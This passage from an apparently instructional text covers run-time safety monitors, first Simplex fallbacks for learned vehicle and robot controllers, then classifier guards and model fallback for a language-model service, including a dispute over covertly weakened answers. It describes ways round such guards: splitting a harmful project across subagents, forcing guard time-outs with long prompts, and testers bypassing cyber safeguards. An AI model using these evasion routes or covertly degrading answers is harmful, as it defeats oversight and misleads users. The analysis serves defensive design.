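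Engineers call this approach run-time assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a case in which the unverified controller was a human. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a tight turn over Arizona and his F-16 went into a dive. The aircraft's automatic ground-collision system levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system would have worked the same way with a neural network flying. According to Hobbs and colleagues, engineers therefore don't have to verify the safety mechanism again when they change the main controller, which is a considerable advantage if that controller needs frequent retraining.

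The switching rule depends on a distinction between a state that breaks no safety rule yet and a state that the system can still keep safe. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything, but no controller can save it. Let *S* be the set of states from which the verified controller can keep the system safe indefinitely, and let *R*(*x*) be the set of states that the system could reach from its current state *x* before the next check. The high-performance controller may keep control only if

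*R*(*x*) ⊆ *S*

which means that every state in *R*(*x*) also belongs to *S*. The set *S* depends on the fallback as well as the danger, so better brakes make it larger and let the high-performance controller keep control for longer.

### When the truck has to brake

Suppose a faster version of the warehouse truck crosses a yard between two buildings at up to 10 metres per second. Its fallback is to brake at 5 metres per second squared until it stops. The brakes take effect 0.3 seconds after a check detects danger, and the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds. By the earlier stopping-distance formula, the fallback can stop the truck from speed *v* before it reaches someone standing at distance *d* if

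*d* ≥ 0.3*v* + *v*²/(2 × 5)

This inequality defines *S*. At 10 metres per second, the truck needs 3 metres for the reaction and 10 for braking. It could travel another metre before the next check, so the monitor has to act when the person is 14 metres away:

(10 × 0.1) + (10 × 0.3) + 10²/(2 × 5) = 1 + 3 + 10 = 14 metres

A monitor that only tested whether the truck would hit someone before the next check would not trigger the brakes until the person was 1 metre away. The truck would then hit them at full speed, because the brakes would not have time to take effect.

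A learned monitor may take longer to react, perhaps because a large network has to process several images. With a reaction time of 0.8 seconds, the truck travels 8 metres before it starts to brake, so the monitor has to act at 19 metres. If the designer installed this monitor but left the threshold at 14 metres, the truck could hit the person at about 7 metres per second. If the monitor can't recognise people more than 14 metres away, the truck can't drive faster than about 8.2 metres per second.

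| Situation | Distance at which the monitor must act |
|---|---:|
| Reaction time of 0.3 s, person standing still | 14 m |
| Reaction time of 0.8 s, person standing still | 19 m |
| Reaction time of 0.3 s, person walking towards the truck at 1.5 m/s | 17.6 m |
| Reaction time of 0.3 s, wet ground that halves the braking | 24 m |

The calculation also assumes that the learned controller can't exceed 10 metres per second. If it could accelerate by 2 metres per second squared between checks, the monitor would have to act at about 14.5 metres. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee derived from a model is invalid if the real system differs significantly from the model, and a wet yard would be enough of a difference here.

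### Switching back to the learned controller

A truck that starts to brake 14 metres from a person stops 1 metre away. Once stopped, it meets the condition for letting the learned controller continue, so that controller could regain control immediately and creep forward until the monitor triggered the brakes again. Rapid switching can also make a system unstable even if each controller is stable by itself. Designers therefore make the condition for switching back to the learned controller stricter than the one for letting it continue.

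One option is to wait until the system is well inside the safe region. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, do this with a pendulum that a motor has to keep upright. Their monitor calculates an instability index from the angles and speeds of the pendulum and its arm:

*I* = *x*ᵀ*Px*

Here *x* is the list of those four measurements, and *P* is a table of weights that the team calculated in advance. The index is 0 at perfect balance, and the fallback should be able to recover as long as the index is below 1. The fallback takes over when the index reaches 1, and the neural network gets control back only when the index falls below 0.1.

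Another option is to keep the fallback in control for a minimum period, called the dwell time. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) sets this to 12.45 seconds for a delivery robot because that was the longest the fallback took in simulation to bring the robot back to its path. A dwell time is simple to implement, but it often keeps the fallback in control longer than necessary.

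A designer can also require a person to approve the switch back. In a second case study, Nesti and colleagues use a small rover that stays stopped after an emergency until an operator acknowledges the stop. This protects against causes the monitor can't measure, but the rover can't do any work until somebody responds.

### Learned controllers in a pendulum, a rover and a delivery robot

The main controller is the easiest place for a learned component in this architecture because the safety argument doesn't depend on it. Nesti and colleagues separated the neural network from the monitor and fallback as far as one computer allows. They used a hypervisor, software that divides a computer into isolated virtual machines, to run the network in one virtual machine and the monitor and fallback in another, so a crash or cyberattack in the first shouldn't disable the second.

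In the pendulum experiment, someone pushed the pendulum hard enough for the network to start losing control. The monitor switched to the fallback, then returned control to the network once the fallback had restored the balance. The monitor also checks that the network's outputs arrive on time. All 10,000 measured cycles met the 4-millisecond limit, but the slowest took 3.976 milliseconds.

The pendulum's monitor checks whether the current state is inside *S*, but it doesn't predict the next state. One bad command could therefore push the pendulum out of the recoverable region before the monitor reacts. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteeing stability requires this prediction. They left it out to save computing time, because they had estimated the region conservatively and the problem never occurred in their experiments.

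The rover drives along a corridor using a laser scanner. Its monitor reduces the scan to three distances, straight ahead and 45 degrees to either side, and does not use the camera because cameras measure distance less reliably. As obstacles get closer, the monitor limits the speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and then stops the rover. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered the stop within 100 milliseconds.

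They also simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands. The monitor limited the speed near the walls, and the rover finished the course without an emergency stop. But the test exposed a weakness in the design. The corridor was only about 2 metres wide, so the team chose small safety zones at the sides because larger ones would have caused many unnecessary stops. They reasoned that the network couldn't command more than 1 metre per second, but the attack removed that limit. Their argument for the small zones had therefore relied on the controller, which the design was supposed to treat as untrusted. These experiments are demonstrations and don't provide a failure rate.

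Jäger and colleagues used simulation to estimate *S* for a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its planned path on a pavement about 2 metres wide. Their fallback steers towards a point 1 metre ahead on the path and never exceeds 0.5 metres per second. They simulated it from nearly 12,000 starting positions on each of 100 random paths, about 1.19 million runs in all. From the positions they accepted as recoverable, the robot never strayed more than 0.681 metres from the path. The robot can move 0.05 metres between checks, so they subtracted that distance and set the limit for switching to the fallback at 0.631 metres.

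The team then ran each controller 30 times on a simulated square track with sharp corners. They included a learned controller whose training they had stopped early to make it unsafe.

| Controller on the square track | Greatest distance from the path | Average speed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Undertrained learned controller alone | 2.753 m | 0.805 m/s |
| Undertrained learned controller with Simplex | 0.936 m | 0.500 m/s |
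| Fully trained learned controller alone | 1.375 m | 0.730 m/s |
| Fully trained learned controller with Simplex | 0.708 m | 0.492 m/s |
| Fallback alone | 0.539 m | 0.490 m/s |

Simplex kept both learned controllers within the 1-metre limit, which neither managed alone. But both strayed farther than the 0.681 metres the analysis had predicted. Jäger and colleagues attribute this to the sharp corners, which created situations their simulations hadn't covered. The robot stayed within the limit because there was room to spare, and on a narrower pavement the same error could have put it in the road.

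The last row also shows that, on this track, the fallback alone was practically as fast as the fully trained controller with Simplex and stayed closer to the path, so the learned controller may not have been worth having there. On a gently curved track, the learned controller raised the average speed from 0.498 to 0.543 metres per second without straying any farther. A designer should make this comparison before adding a learned controller, because the learned controller and monitor are unnecessary if the fallback is good enough to run the system all the time.

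### A learned fallback whose plans are checked at run time

It is sometimes impossible to verify a useful fallback in advance. For example, a fallback that keeps a group of aircraft apart may need an optimisation program or a neural network. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) propose a design in which the decision module checks the fallback's plans during operation, so neither controller has to be verified.

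At each step, the main controller proposes one command. The fallback controller computes a plan that begins with that command and ends in a condition that is safe indefinitely, such as a standstill. The decision module predicts the states the plan could lead to under possible disturbances. If every predicted state is safe, the module stores the plan and carries out the first command. If the plan is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the module continues with the last plan it accepted.

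The yard truck's plan might be to drive on for 0.1 seconds and then brake until it stops. With a person 14 metres away, this plan just passes the check, so the truck drives on another metre. At 13 metres, a new plan to drive on before braking would fail the check. The decision module then uses the stored plan, whose next command is to brake, and the truck stops just in time.

Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system stays safe whatever the two controllers do, provided that it starts with a safe plan and the decision module accepts only safe plans. This holds because, at every step, the module either keeps a safe plan or replaces it with another safe one. A module that rejected every new plan would also meet this condition, but the truck would never move, so they prove a second result, called transparency. The main controller keeps control throughout if its commands always leave a way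 to stay safe, the fallback controller finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the decision module accepts every safe plan. If the fallback controller does take over, the main controller regains control as soon as the decision module accepts a new plan, without a separate rule.

In one case study, neural networks with direct control of a group of simulated F-16s steered them into a collision. With the run-time checks, 15 aircraft crossed a circle without coming within 1,500 feet of each other.

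Engineers don't have to verify the fallback, but they have to trust the prediction instead. If the model assumes dry ground and the yard is wet, the decision module could approve a plan that ends in a collision. The model also has to include everything a person in the yard might do during the plan, but allowing for a sudden sprint in any direction would make the truck very cautious. The check has to finish quickly too, because if it regularly runs out of time, the truck will remain safe but spend much of the day braking.

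### When the monitor has the wrong picture

All of these proofs take the system's state as given and cover only what the decision module does with it. Suppose a person is standing 12 metres from the truck, but the learned detector reports an empty yard. The decision module correctly applies its verified rule to that report and concludes that the truck can continue, so nothing activates the fallback.

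A designer can allow for an error of limited size. If the reported distance could be wrong by up to 2 metres, the designer can raise the threshold from 14 metres to 16. That doesn't help when the system misses a person entirely, because there is no reported distance to compare with the threshold. Ferreira and colleagues point out that traditional safety monitors often assume perception is reliable.

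Their survey covers one response, the perception monitor, which looks for signs that the learned perception is wrong. It can check whether results make sense over time. For example, an object that keeps appearing and disappearing in successive video frames suggests the detector is unreliable. It can also compare the results with another sensor, such as a laser scanner or a second camera. A check over time doesn't help if the detector never finds a person. A laser scanner could still detect that something is there, though not that it is a person.

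Many perception monitors look for unfamiliar inputs instead, on the theory that a network is more likely to be wrong about them. Ferreira and colleagues criticise this approach because a network can handle some unfamiliar images correctly and get some familiar ones wrong. They recommend testing monitors on the network's actual mistakes. They also report that studies of these methods conflict, and that several methods did well in their original papers but poorly in an independent comparison. A designer therefore can't assume that adding a perception monitor restores the guarantee.

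*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes that learned perception should report "unknown" when its assumptions fail, and give the conditions under which its other results are reliable. The research agenda then places a Simplex layer around the learned controller. The decision module could act on an "unknown", for instance by treating the unidentified part of the yard as occupied. But this requires the perception system to detect its own uncertainty, which overconfident networks often fail to do.

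Perception Simplex takes a different approach by giving the safety layer an easier question. A simple geometric algorithm uses laser measurements to find out whether an obstacle exists, without identifying it. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues describe this design in a paper on its successor, *Synergistic Simplex* (2026). The algorithm is guaranteed to detect an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* if

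*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*

where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm. Take invented values of 0.02 for *k* and 0.1 metres for *b*. An obstacle 14 metres away must then be at least 0.38 metres tall. If someone lying on the ground is only 0.25 metres tall, the algorithm is guaranteed to detect them only within 7.5 metres. The yard truck would have to keep below about 6.9 metres per second to be sure of stopping.

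The safety layer brakes the vehicle to a full stop if it finds an obstacle on the route that the learned perception missed. But it can't determine which lane an obstacle is in, so it may also stop for a parked car that the vehicle would have passed safely.

### Synergistic Simplex

Synergistic Simplex lets the two layers exchange information to reduce these unnecessary stops. The learned layer sends lane positions to the safety layer. The safety layer then brakes for obstacles in the vehicle's own lane, only releases the throttle for those in an adjacent lane, and ignores those farther to the side.

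When the safety layer rejects a command, it can also send the positions of the obstacles back to the learned layer and request a new plan. It uses the new plan only if that plan passes the same safety check, and brakes otherwise. This design is easy to justify because the learned layer can propose plans but can't approve them.

Letting the safety layer use learned information is harder to defend. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that certification standards prohibit this when nobody can verify the information. They argue for an exception if the learned function it comes from is independent of the function being checked, meaning neither supplies information to the other. Lane detection can qualify, but an earlier processing step that feeds the obstacle detector can't, because one fault there could hide an obstacle from both layers.

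The proof covers cases where the obstacle detector fails but lane detection works. Bansal and colleagues also calculate the risk when both fail. Let *f*₁ be the chance that the lane fault leads directly to a dangerous action, *f*₂ the chance that the obstacle fault does so if no safety layer intervenes, and *f*₃ the chance that the lane fault misleads the safety layer.

| Design | Chance of a dangerous action when both functions fail | With *f*₁ = 0.2, *f*₂ = 0.9, *f*₃ = 0.5 |
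|---|---|---:|
| Perception Simplex | *f*₁ | 20% |
| Synergistic Simplex | *f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃(1 − *f*₁) | 56% |
| No safety layer | *f*₁ + *f*₂(1 − *f*₁) | 92% |

The values in the last column are invented. Bansal and colleagues describe the added risk of Synergistic Simplex as marginal, but the formula doesn't ensure that. If the learned detector misses a person in front of the vehicle and the lane detector misplaces the lane boundary, Perception Simplex would still brake for the person, whereas Synergistic Simplex might only release the throttle.

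The two failures could easily have a common cause. In the driving model the team tested, a single end-to-end system outputs both lane positions and obstacles from the same camera and laser inputs. The independence condition rules out information flowing from one function to the other, but not a shared input that causes both to fail.

The team tested the lane link in CARLA, a driving simulator. To imitate a missed obstacle, they recorded the learned system's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. They ran each design ten times in each situation.

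| Design | Collisions, obstacle in the vehicle's lane | Routes completed, obstacle in the vehicle's lane | Routes completed, obstacle in a neighbouring lane |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Learned system alone | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex, lane link only | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Lane information removed most of the unnecessary stops, and none of the designs hit the obstacle in the neighbouring lane in these runs. The improvement from one completed route to seven is hard to attribute to chance. The collision figures are much weaker evidence, because ten runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate as high as 26%. Confidence in the design therefore has to come mainly from the proof and its assumptions.

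The driving model in CARLA couldn't accept obstacle positions from the safety layer, so the team tested replanning separately in nuPlan, another simulator. There, the vehicle completed 29 of 39 runs past an obstacle in its own lane. It succeeded when the planner began to change lanes before the vehicle entered the braking zone. The tests never combined both links in one vehicle.

The proof also assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles don't move. Bansal and colleagues explain that it still applies to obstacles moving away, which could cover much highway traffic. It doesn't cover a worker who walks into the truck's path, so a warehouse operator couldn't rely on it for the most common danger in the yard.

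### NVIDIA's two driving systems

At the CES trade show in January 2026, NVIDIA presented a commercial pairing of this general kind in driving software for a Mercedes-Benz car. An end-to-end learned model does most of the driving, and a classical safety stack runs in parallel. A classical stack divides driving into separate steps, such as finding objects and planning a route around them, and uses more rules written by engineers. NVIDIA says the classical stack provides redundancy and safety guardrails, and that an evaluator hands control to it when confidence in the learned model is too low.

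These are NVIDIA's own claims. The arrangement resembles Simplex, but running two driving systems doesn't by itself provide the Simplex guarantee. For that, NVIDIA would have to show that the evaluator always switches to the classical stack while that stack can still keep the car safe, and that the two systems don't miss the same pedestrian. They could both miss one because classical driving systems often use neural networks to recognise objects, even though their planning follows written rules.

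### Frequent switching and harsh fallbacks

There is good evidence that a cautious monitor can switch to the fallback so often that the learned controller is hardly used. Perception Simplex completed only one route in ten when the obstacle was in the next lane, and Jäger and colleagues' robot lost almost all its speed advantage on the square track. With that robot's dwell time of 12.45 seconds, one unnecessary switch a minute would leave the fallback in control about a fifth of the time.

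Part of the problem is that engineers usually underestimate *S* as a precaution. More accurate estimates, faster reactions or a more capable fallback would allow later switching. Jäger and colleagues suggest using several fallback controllers for different situations, and replacing the fixed dwell time with an average to allow some earlier switches, though the latter would require stricter monitoring. But they conclude that any gain from the learned controller has to stay within what the fallback can make safe. If the truck's brakes can't stop it from 15 metres per second in the available space, a better driving network doesn't make that speed acceptable.

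The other half of the objection is that the fallback itself can hurt someone. Ferreira and colleagues point out that emergency braking may be unsafe on a highway, and that giving control back to a human driver is hazardous when the driver must react quickly. The definition of *S* therefore has to account for the dangers the fallback creates. Suppose a second truck follows the first at 10 metres per second, with equally good brakes and a reaction time of 0.8 seconds, so it needs a gap of at least 8 metres. If the gap is only 5 metres, emergency braking would cause a rear-end collision, so the state isn't in *S* even if the first truck has plenty of room ahead.

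A gentler fallback can prevent some of this harm, but it has to start sooner. If the truck's load would slide under braking harder than 2 metres per second squared, the fallback has to stay within that limit. Stopping from 10 metres per second then takes 25 metres instead of 10, so the monitor has to act at 29 metres instead of 14. A gentler fallback therefore strengthens the first half of the objection, unless the truck also drives more slowly.

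Designers can soften this trade-off by giving the monitor responses between doing nothing and taking over completely. The rover's speed limits and the throttle release in Synergistic Simplex are simple examples. Hobbs and colleagues describe a more general method, active set invariance filtering, which changes the main controller's command only as much as safety requires. For the yard truck, this could mean a speed limit that falls with the distance to the person, from 10 metres per second at 14 metres to about 5.3 at 5 metres. Keeping to that limit would still require fairly hard braking, initially at more than 4 metres per second squared. The main benefit is that the learned controller keeps steering, and the truck can speed up again as soon as the person moves away.

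The right fallback also depends on what counts as safe for the machine. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a car could steer to the side of the road before stopping, and that a group of aircraft could fly in separate circles until a person intervenes. Such manoeuvres may depend on the perception system that has just failed. A car can't use faulty cameras to find the hard shoulder, so it needs another sensor to do so, or a plan it made and checked while the cameras still worked.

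## Choosing what a language-model service does when a guard fires

Unlike a truck, a chat service can stop immediately, so its designer has more options when a guard flags a request. The service can refuse the request, pass it to a less capable model, ask for proof of a legitimate purpose, hold it for a human reviewer, or log the flag and answer anyway. This choice determines how much trouble a false alarm causes, which affects how cautious the guard can be.

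### What each response costs

If the guard misses an unsafe request, the user gets the full answer, whatever response to a flag the designer chose. Harm can also occur after the guard correctly flags a request, and the possible responses differ in how well they prevent it.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Harm that can still follow a correct flag |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The user gets no help and may leave | Little from this request, but the user can rephrase it |
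| Use a less capable model | A weaker answer, possibly for the rest of the conversation | Whatever the weaker model can help with |
| Ask for verification | Delay and paperwork, and some honest users won't qualify | Misuse by someone who passed the check or stole an account |
| Send to a person | A wait, and a stranger reads a private conversation | Whatever the reviewer wrongly approves |
| Log and continue | Almost nothing, apart from some privacy | The whole answer, since a review can only stop later requests |

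A cheaper false alarm lets the designer lower the guard's threshold, which reduces misses. Suppose the guard estimates a probability *p* that a request is harmful. Acting on a harmless request costs *F*, and acting on a harmful one prevents a share *r* of the harm *H*. Acting is worthwhile if *prH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, or

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *rH*)

In an invented example, wrongly refusing an honest user causes a loss of 1, and answering a harmful request causes a loss of 99. If a refusal prevents all of the harm, the service should refuse when *p*, the probability that the request is harmful, is above 1%. If switching to a weaker model causes an honest user a loss of only 0.2 but prevents 90% of the harm, the service should switch when *p* is above about 0.22%, less than a quarter of the threshold for refusing.

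Anthropic used similar reasoning for Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026. Flagged requests can pass to a model from Anthropic's less capable Opus series. In the launch post, Anthropic calls an Opus answer a far better experience than a refusal, and says it tuned the safeguards cautiously so it could release the model sooner. The safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but they covered most requests about biology and chemistry. Refusing those requests outright would probably have driven away many biologists.

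Verification suits people whose ordinary work looks dangerous, such as those who test networks for weaknesses. Anthropic runs verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, but they require users to apply in advance, so they don't help someone who needs an answer immediately. Verification can also be impossible when a service needs it. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. Access returned on 1 July.

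Human review is expensive at the scale of a chat service. If a service handles 10 million exchanges a day and flags 0.05% of them, reviewers have 5,000 cases a day, or 250 hours of work at three minutes each. Reviewers who mostly see false alarms may also start approving cases out of habit, as many Claude Code users apparently did with permission requests.

Logging works better for harm that builds up over many requests. Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to find attacks that no single request reveals and partly to identify false alarms. It records every time an employee looks at the data.

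### Failing open and failing closed

A guard can also time out without returning a verdict. The service then either lets the request through (failing open) or withholds the answer (failing closed).

Suppose a guard misses 2% of unsafe requests, flags 0.05% of safe ones, and times out on 1% of all requests. If the service fails open, the miss rate becomes

0.99 × 2% + 1% = 2.98%

If the guard fails closed, the miss rate falls slightly, but about 1.05% of safe requests get no answer, 21 times as many as before. Even a short outage can therefore matter more than the guard's measured error rates.

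The calculation assumes that time-outs are random. If very long prompts slow the guard down, an attacker can send them deliberately, and a service that fails open will answer nearly all of them unchecked. Failing open is reasonable for a monitor that only writes to a log, but much harder to justify for a guard that keeps an agent from deleting a database, where a delay does much less harm than a mistake.

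If the guard stops responding halfway through a streamed answer, the service can pause the answer and wait, but the user already has the first half. The service can also send requests to a less capable model while the guard is down, but this is safe only if that model would be acceptable without the guard.

### How Fable 5 passes a request to Opus

Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted partners. Its classifiers check for offensive cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and certain work on building large language models. They also check for distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing model. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a flag can come from text the user never typed.

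In Anthropic's own apps, switching is on by default. The user gets a notice, and a label shows which model answered. If users turn switching off, a flag pauses the conversation until they edit the message or send it to another model themselves.

Developers who build on Fable 5 use the API, the interface through which their software sends requests, and there the default is a refusal. A developer can ask the API to retry flagged requests on another model. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* gives the rules for that setting:

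| What happens | What the application receives |
|---|---|
| A classifier flags the request before any output | An answer from the fallback model, after a longer wait |
| A classifier flags a streaming answer partway through | Fable's text so far, a marker, then the fallback model's continuation |
| A classifier flags an answer the application isn't streaming | A new answer from the fallback model, without Fable's partial text |
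| The fallback model is overloaded or over its usage limit | The original refusal, with the name of a model to try directly |
| The fallback model also declines, and no others are listed | The fallback model's refusal |
| Fable itself is overloaded | An error, with no fallback |

When the fallback model is unavailable, the service fails closed, returning a refusal to the application and never an unchecked answer from Fable. Anthropic warns developers to reserve enough capacity on the fallback model, because otherwise requests that should fall back will be refused under heavy traffic.

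When the switch happens partway through a response, the fallback model receives the text that Fable has already written and continues from there. It doesn't receive Fable's private reasoning, and the developer has to drop any unfinished tool call from the conversation before the next turn. But the text may contain useful work. On ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get towards turning a software flaw into an attack, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). A weaker model that takes over at that point may start from a better position than it could have reached alone.

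It is uncertain how much this helps an attacker. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5 gives no more help with cyberattacks than Opus 4.8, the fallback at launch, because the classifiers consistently fired in its cyber tests. But it didn't publish cyber results for Fable with the fallback running. The launch post reports that the classifiers kept Fable from making any progress on cyber tasks, but in that test they blocked the response instead of falling back to Opus. Neither result measures what the two models can do in sequence.

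### Why later turns stay on the fallback

After a switch, the flagged text stays in the conversation until someone removes it, whereas the yard truck's danger ends when the person walks away. Fable's classifiers would probably flag the text again on every turn, so the API records which model answered and, for about an hour, sends later requests in that conversation directly to that model. In the apps, the model picker stays on Opus until the user changes it. Switching back may trigger the same flag, though editing the earlier message often helps.

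One false alarm can therefore affect a whole task. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of coding work in a command-line environment, Fable 5 scored 84.3% and the unguarded Mythos 5 scored 88%. Fable fell back to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of trials and stayed there until the trial ended. If those trials account for the whole difference, they lost about

3.7 / 0.209 ≈ 18 percentage points

on average. Opus 4.8 scored only 5.3 points below Mythos 5 on the full test, so this is more than the usual gap between the models. The flagged tasks may have been unusually hard for Opus, or changing models partway may have caused problems. Chance could also explain some of it.

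### Why each subagent falls back separately

An agent can hand parts of a job to subagents, which send their own requests to the model. Fallback is set per request, and no setting covers a whole account or session. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) explain in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that only the agent that receives a refusal moves to the fallback model, while the others continue on Fable.

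Moving only the flagged subagent to Opus, the weaker model, limits the damage from a false alarm. If one of five subagents reads a virology paper and triggers a flag, the other four keep the stronger model. The disadvantage is that someone could divide a harmful project into pieces that look harmless separately. Moving one piece to Opus doesn't restrict the rest, so detecting the project may depend on the logs.

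### When an application omits the fallback setting

Because the setting applies to single requests, developers can easily leave it out of some of them. Suppose a company builds a study assistant for biology students and turns on the fallback for its main chat box. A student asks about viral proteins, one of Fable's classifiers flags the question, and Opus answers instead. The student then presses a "try again" button. If the code behind that button builds its own request without the setting, the classifiers flag the question again and the student gets a refusal.

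Bricken and colleagues warn that retry buttons and requests that continue after a tool call often have this fault. Subagents can have it too, because a request made while a tool is running doesn't inherit the setting. The missing setting makes every false alarm on that path as bad as a refusal, though it doesn't release a dangerous answer.

The company may not notice refusals if its monitoring counts only errors, because the API reports a refusal as a successful request. Anthropic recommends counting refusals and fallback answers separately and raising an alert when the two numbers diverge.

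The same application can also behave differently on another platform. Inspect, a model-testing tool from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), ignores the setting on several cloud services and in batch mode, but gives a warning. A tester who misses the warning could record refusals where ordinary users would get answers from Opus.

### The dispute over hidden safeguards

At launch, Fable 5 responded differently to requests about developing advanced language models. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original system card, which said the safeguards for these requests "will not be visible to the user." Fable would keep answering, but Anthropic would make the answers less effective by altering the prompt, the model's activations or a small set of its parameters. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic,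 from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Anthropic restricted these requests because Fable could help other developers build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms already prohibited using Claude to build competing models, and it argued that the safeguards would stop those most willing to break those terms. In *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), a spokesperson also said that the restrictions protect the US and allied lead in advanced chips and the software that runs them.

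In a statement that Willison reproduces in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), Anthropic explained that it hid the safeguard so that it could be narrower, with very few false alarms, and ready sooner. A visible safeguard takes longer because users can probe it, so it has to be robust. Secrecy does help, since an attacker who can't tell when a guard has fired has trouble finding its gaps.

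Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, collected several of the critics' objections the day after the launch. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, objected to losing access "in an under the table fashion" and called Anthropic anti-science. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for its own AI research. He thought the frontier would keep advancing while the imbalance of power grew. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, feared that the restrictions would slow work on diseases such as cancer.

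Anthropic ended the secrecy within about a day and apologised, saying it had made "the wrong tradeoff." Flagged requests would now pass visibly to Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason for each refusal. Anthropic also warned that users might get more false alarms while it refined the classifiers.

The critics' stronger argument was that users couldn't tell when the safeguard had fired. A researcher who unknowingly receives a deliberately weakened answer may spend days looking for a mistake in their own work, and has no reason to rephrase the question or try another model. Anthropic also relies on users to report false alarms, which they can't do if they don't know a safeguard fired. The low false-alarm rate that justified the secrecy would therefore have been hard to check.

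Making the safeguard visible didn't answer the objections to the restriction itself. Howard's complaint applies equally to a visible fallback, and Willison wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals. Whether the restriction is justified depends mainly on whether other developers would be more dangerous with Fable's help than Anthropic is with its own lead, and the change provides no evidence about that.

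### Why Opus can serve as a fallback

Unlike the verified fallback in a control system, Opus 4.8 comes with no proof of safety. It is an acceptable fallback because it lacks some of Fable's dangerous abilities, has safeguards of its own, and was already available to the public. In cyber tests that Anthropic ran on the models, the size of the gap depended on the task:

| Task | Mythos 5, safeguards off | Opus 4.8 |
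|---|---:|---:|
| Build a full working exploit for flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine | 88.4% | 8.8% |
| Find a flaw in open-source software and gain at least some control over memory | 32.4% | 18.2% |
| Reproduce a known flaw from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% |

In the table, Opus 4.8 built a working Firefox exploit in only about 22 of 250 attempts, but it reproduced known flaws almost as often as Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) therefore overstates the case when it says that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. Falling back to Opus removes much of the danger the stronger model adds, but leaves whatever danger Opus already posed.

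Opus, the weaker model, answers in place of Fable only when a classifier fires. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute found a way past Fable's cyber safeguards for single questions in a few hours. After about two more days, they could sometimes get several steps of an attack, though not reliably a complete one. Fable itself answered in those cases, so Opus being weaker offered no protection.

If a fallback model is safe because it lacks certain abilities, a more capable replacement may not be safe, even if the classifiers haven't changed. This is an inference, since Anthropic doesn't state it as a general rule, but its later decisions are consistent with it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5 is better at biology than Opus 4.8 but less capable than Fable 5 at the long research tasks that could create significant risk. Fable 5's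 flagged biology requests now go to Opus 5, while its flagged cyber requests still go to Opus 4.8. Opus 5 has its own cyber classifiers, which also send flagged requests to Opus 4.8.

The next model, Opus 5.5, is capable enough in biology that Anthropic gave it classifiers similar to Fable's, with Opus 5 as the fallback. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* lists Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 as permitted fallbacks for Fable, but not Opus 5.5. At launch, the system card described the fallback in the apps as the most recent Opus model. If Anthropic had followed that description, Fable's flagged biology requests would now go to a model that needs a biology guard itself.

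## Detecting drift in a safety component

A guard can become much less effective even if nobody changes the guard, its threshold or its fallback. To detect this, the operator needs evidence that the service doesn't produce by itself.

### Four sources of drift

In a chat service, drift can come from legitimate users, the guarded model, attackers or the company's policy.

| What changes | Example | An early sign |
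|---|---|---|
| Legitimate use | A nursing school adopts the service, and its students ask about lethal doses | More flags and more successful appeals on one topic |
| The guarded model | The company installs a new language model | The guard's scores jump on the release date, even when engineers replay old prompts |
| Attackers | People share a new code for asking about explosives | Abuse reports or red-teamers turn up harmful exchanges that the guard scored as safe |
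| The policy | The company prohibits advice that it used to allow | Reviewers disagree with the guard about old cases whose scores haven't moved |

Changes in legitimate use can also raise the miss rate. If users start pasting in very long documents, a probe trained on short prompts may miss attacks hidden in those documents, as some of Google DeepMind's probes did.

Software that compares this month's inputs with last month's detects only some of these changes. In *Evolvability of Machine Learning-based Systems*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and Raibulet call a change in the inputs virtual drift and a change in the right answer for a given input real drift. A new policy causes real drift, which such software can't detect if the prompts look the same.

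### Why a steady flag rate can hide a rising miss rate

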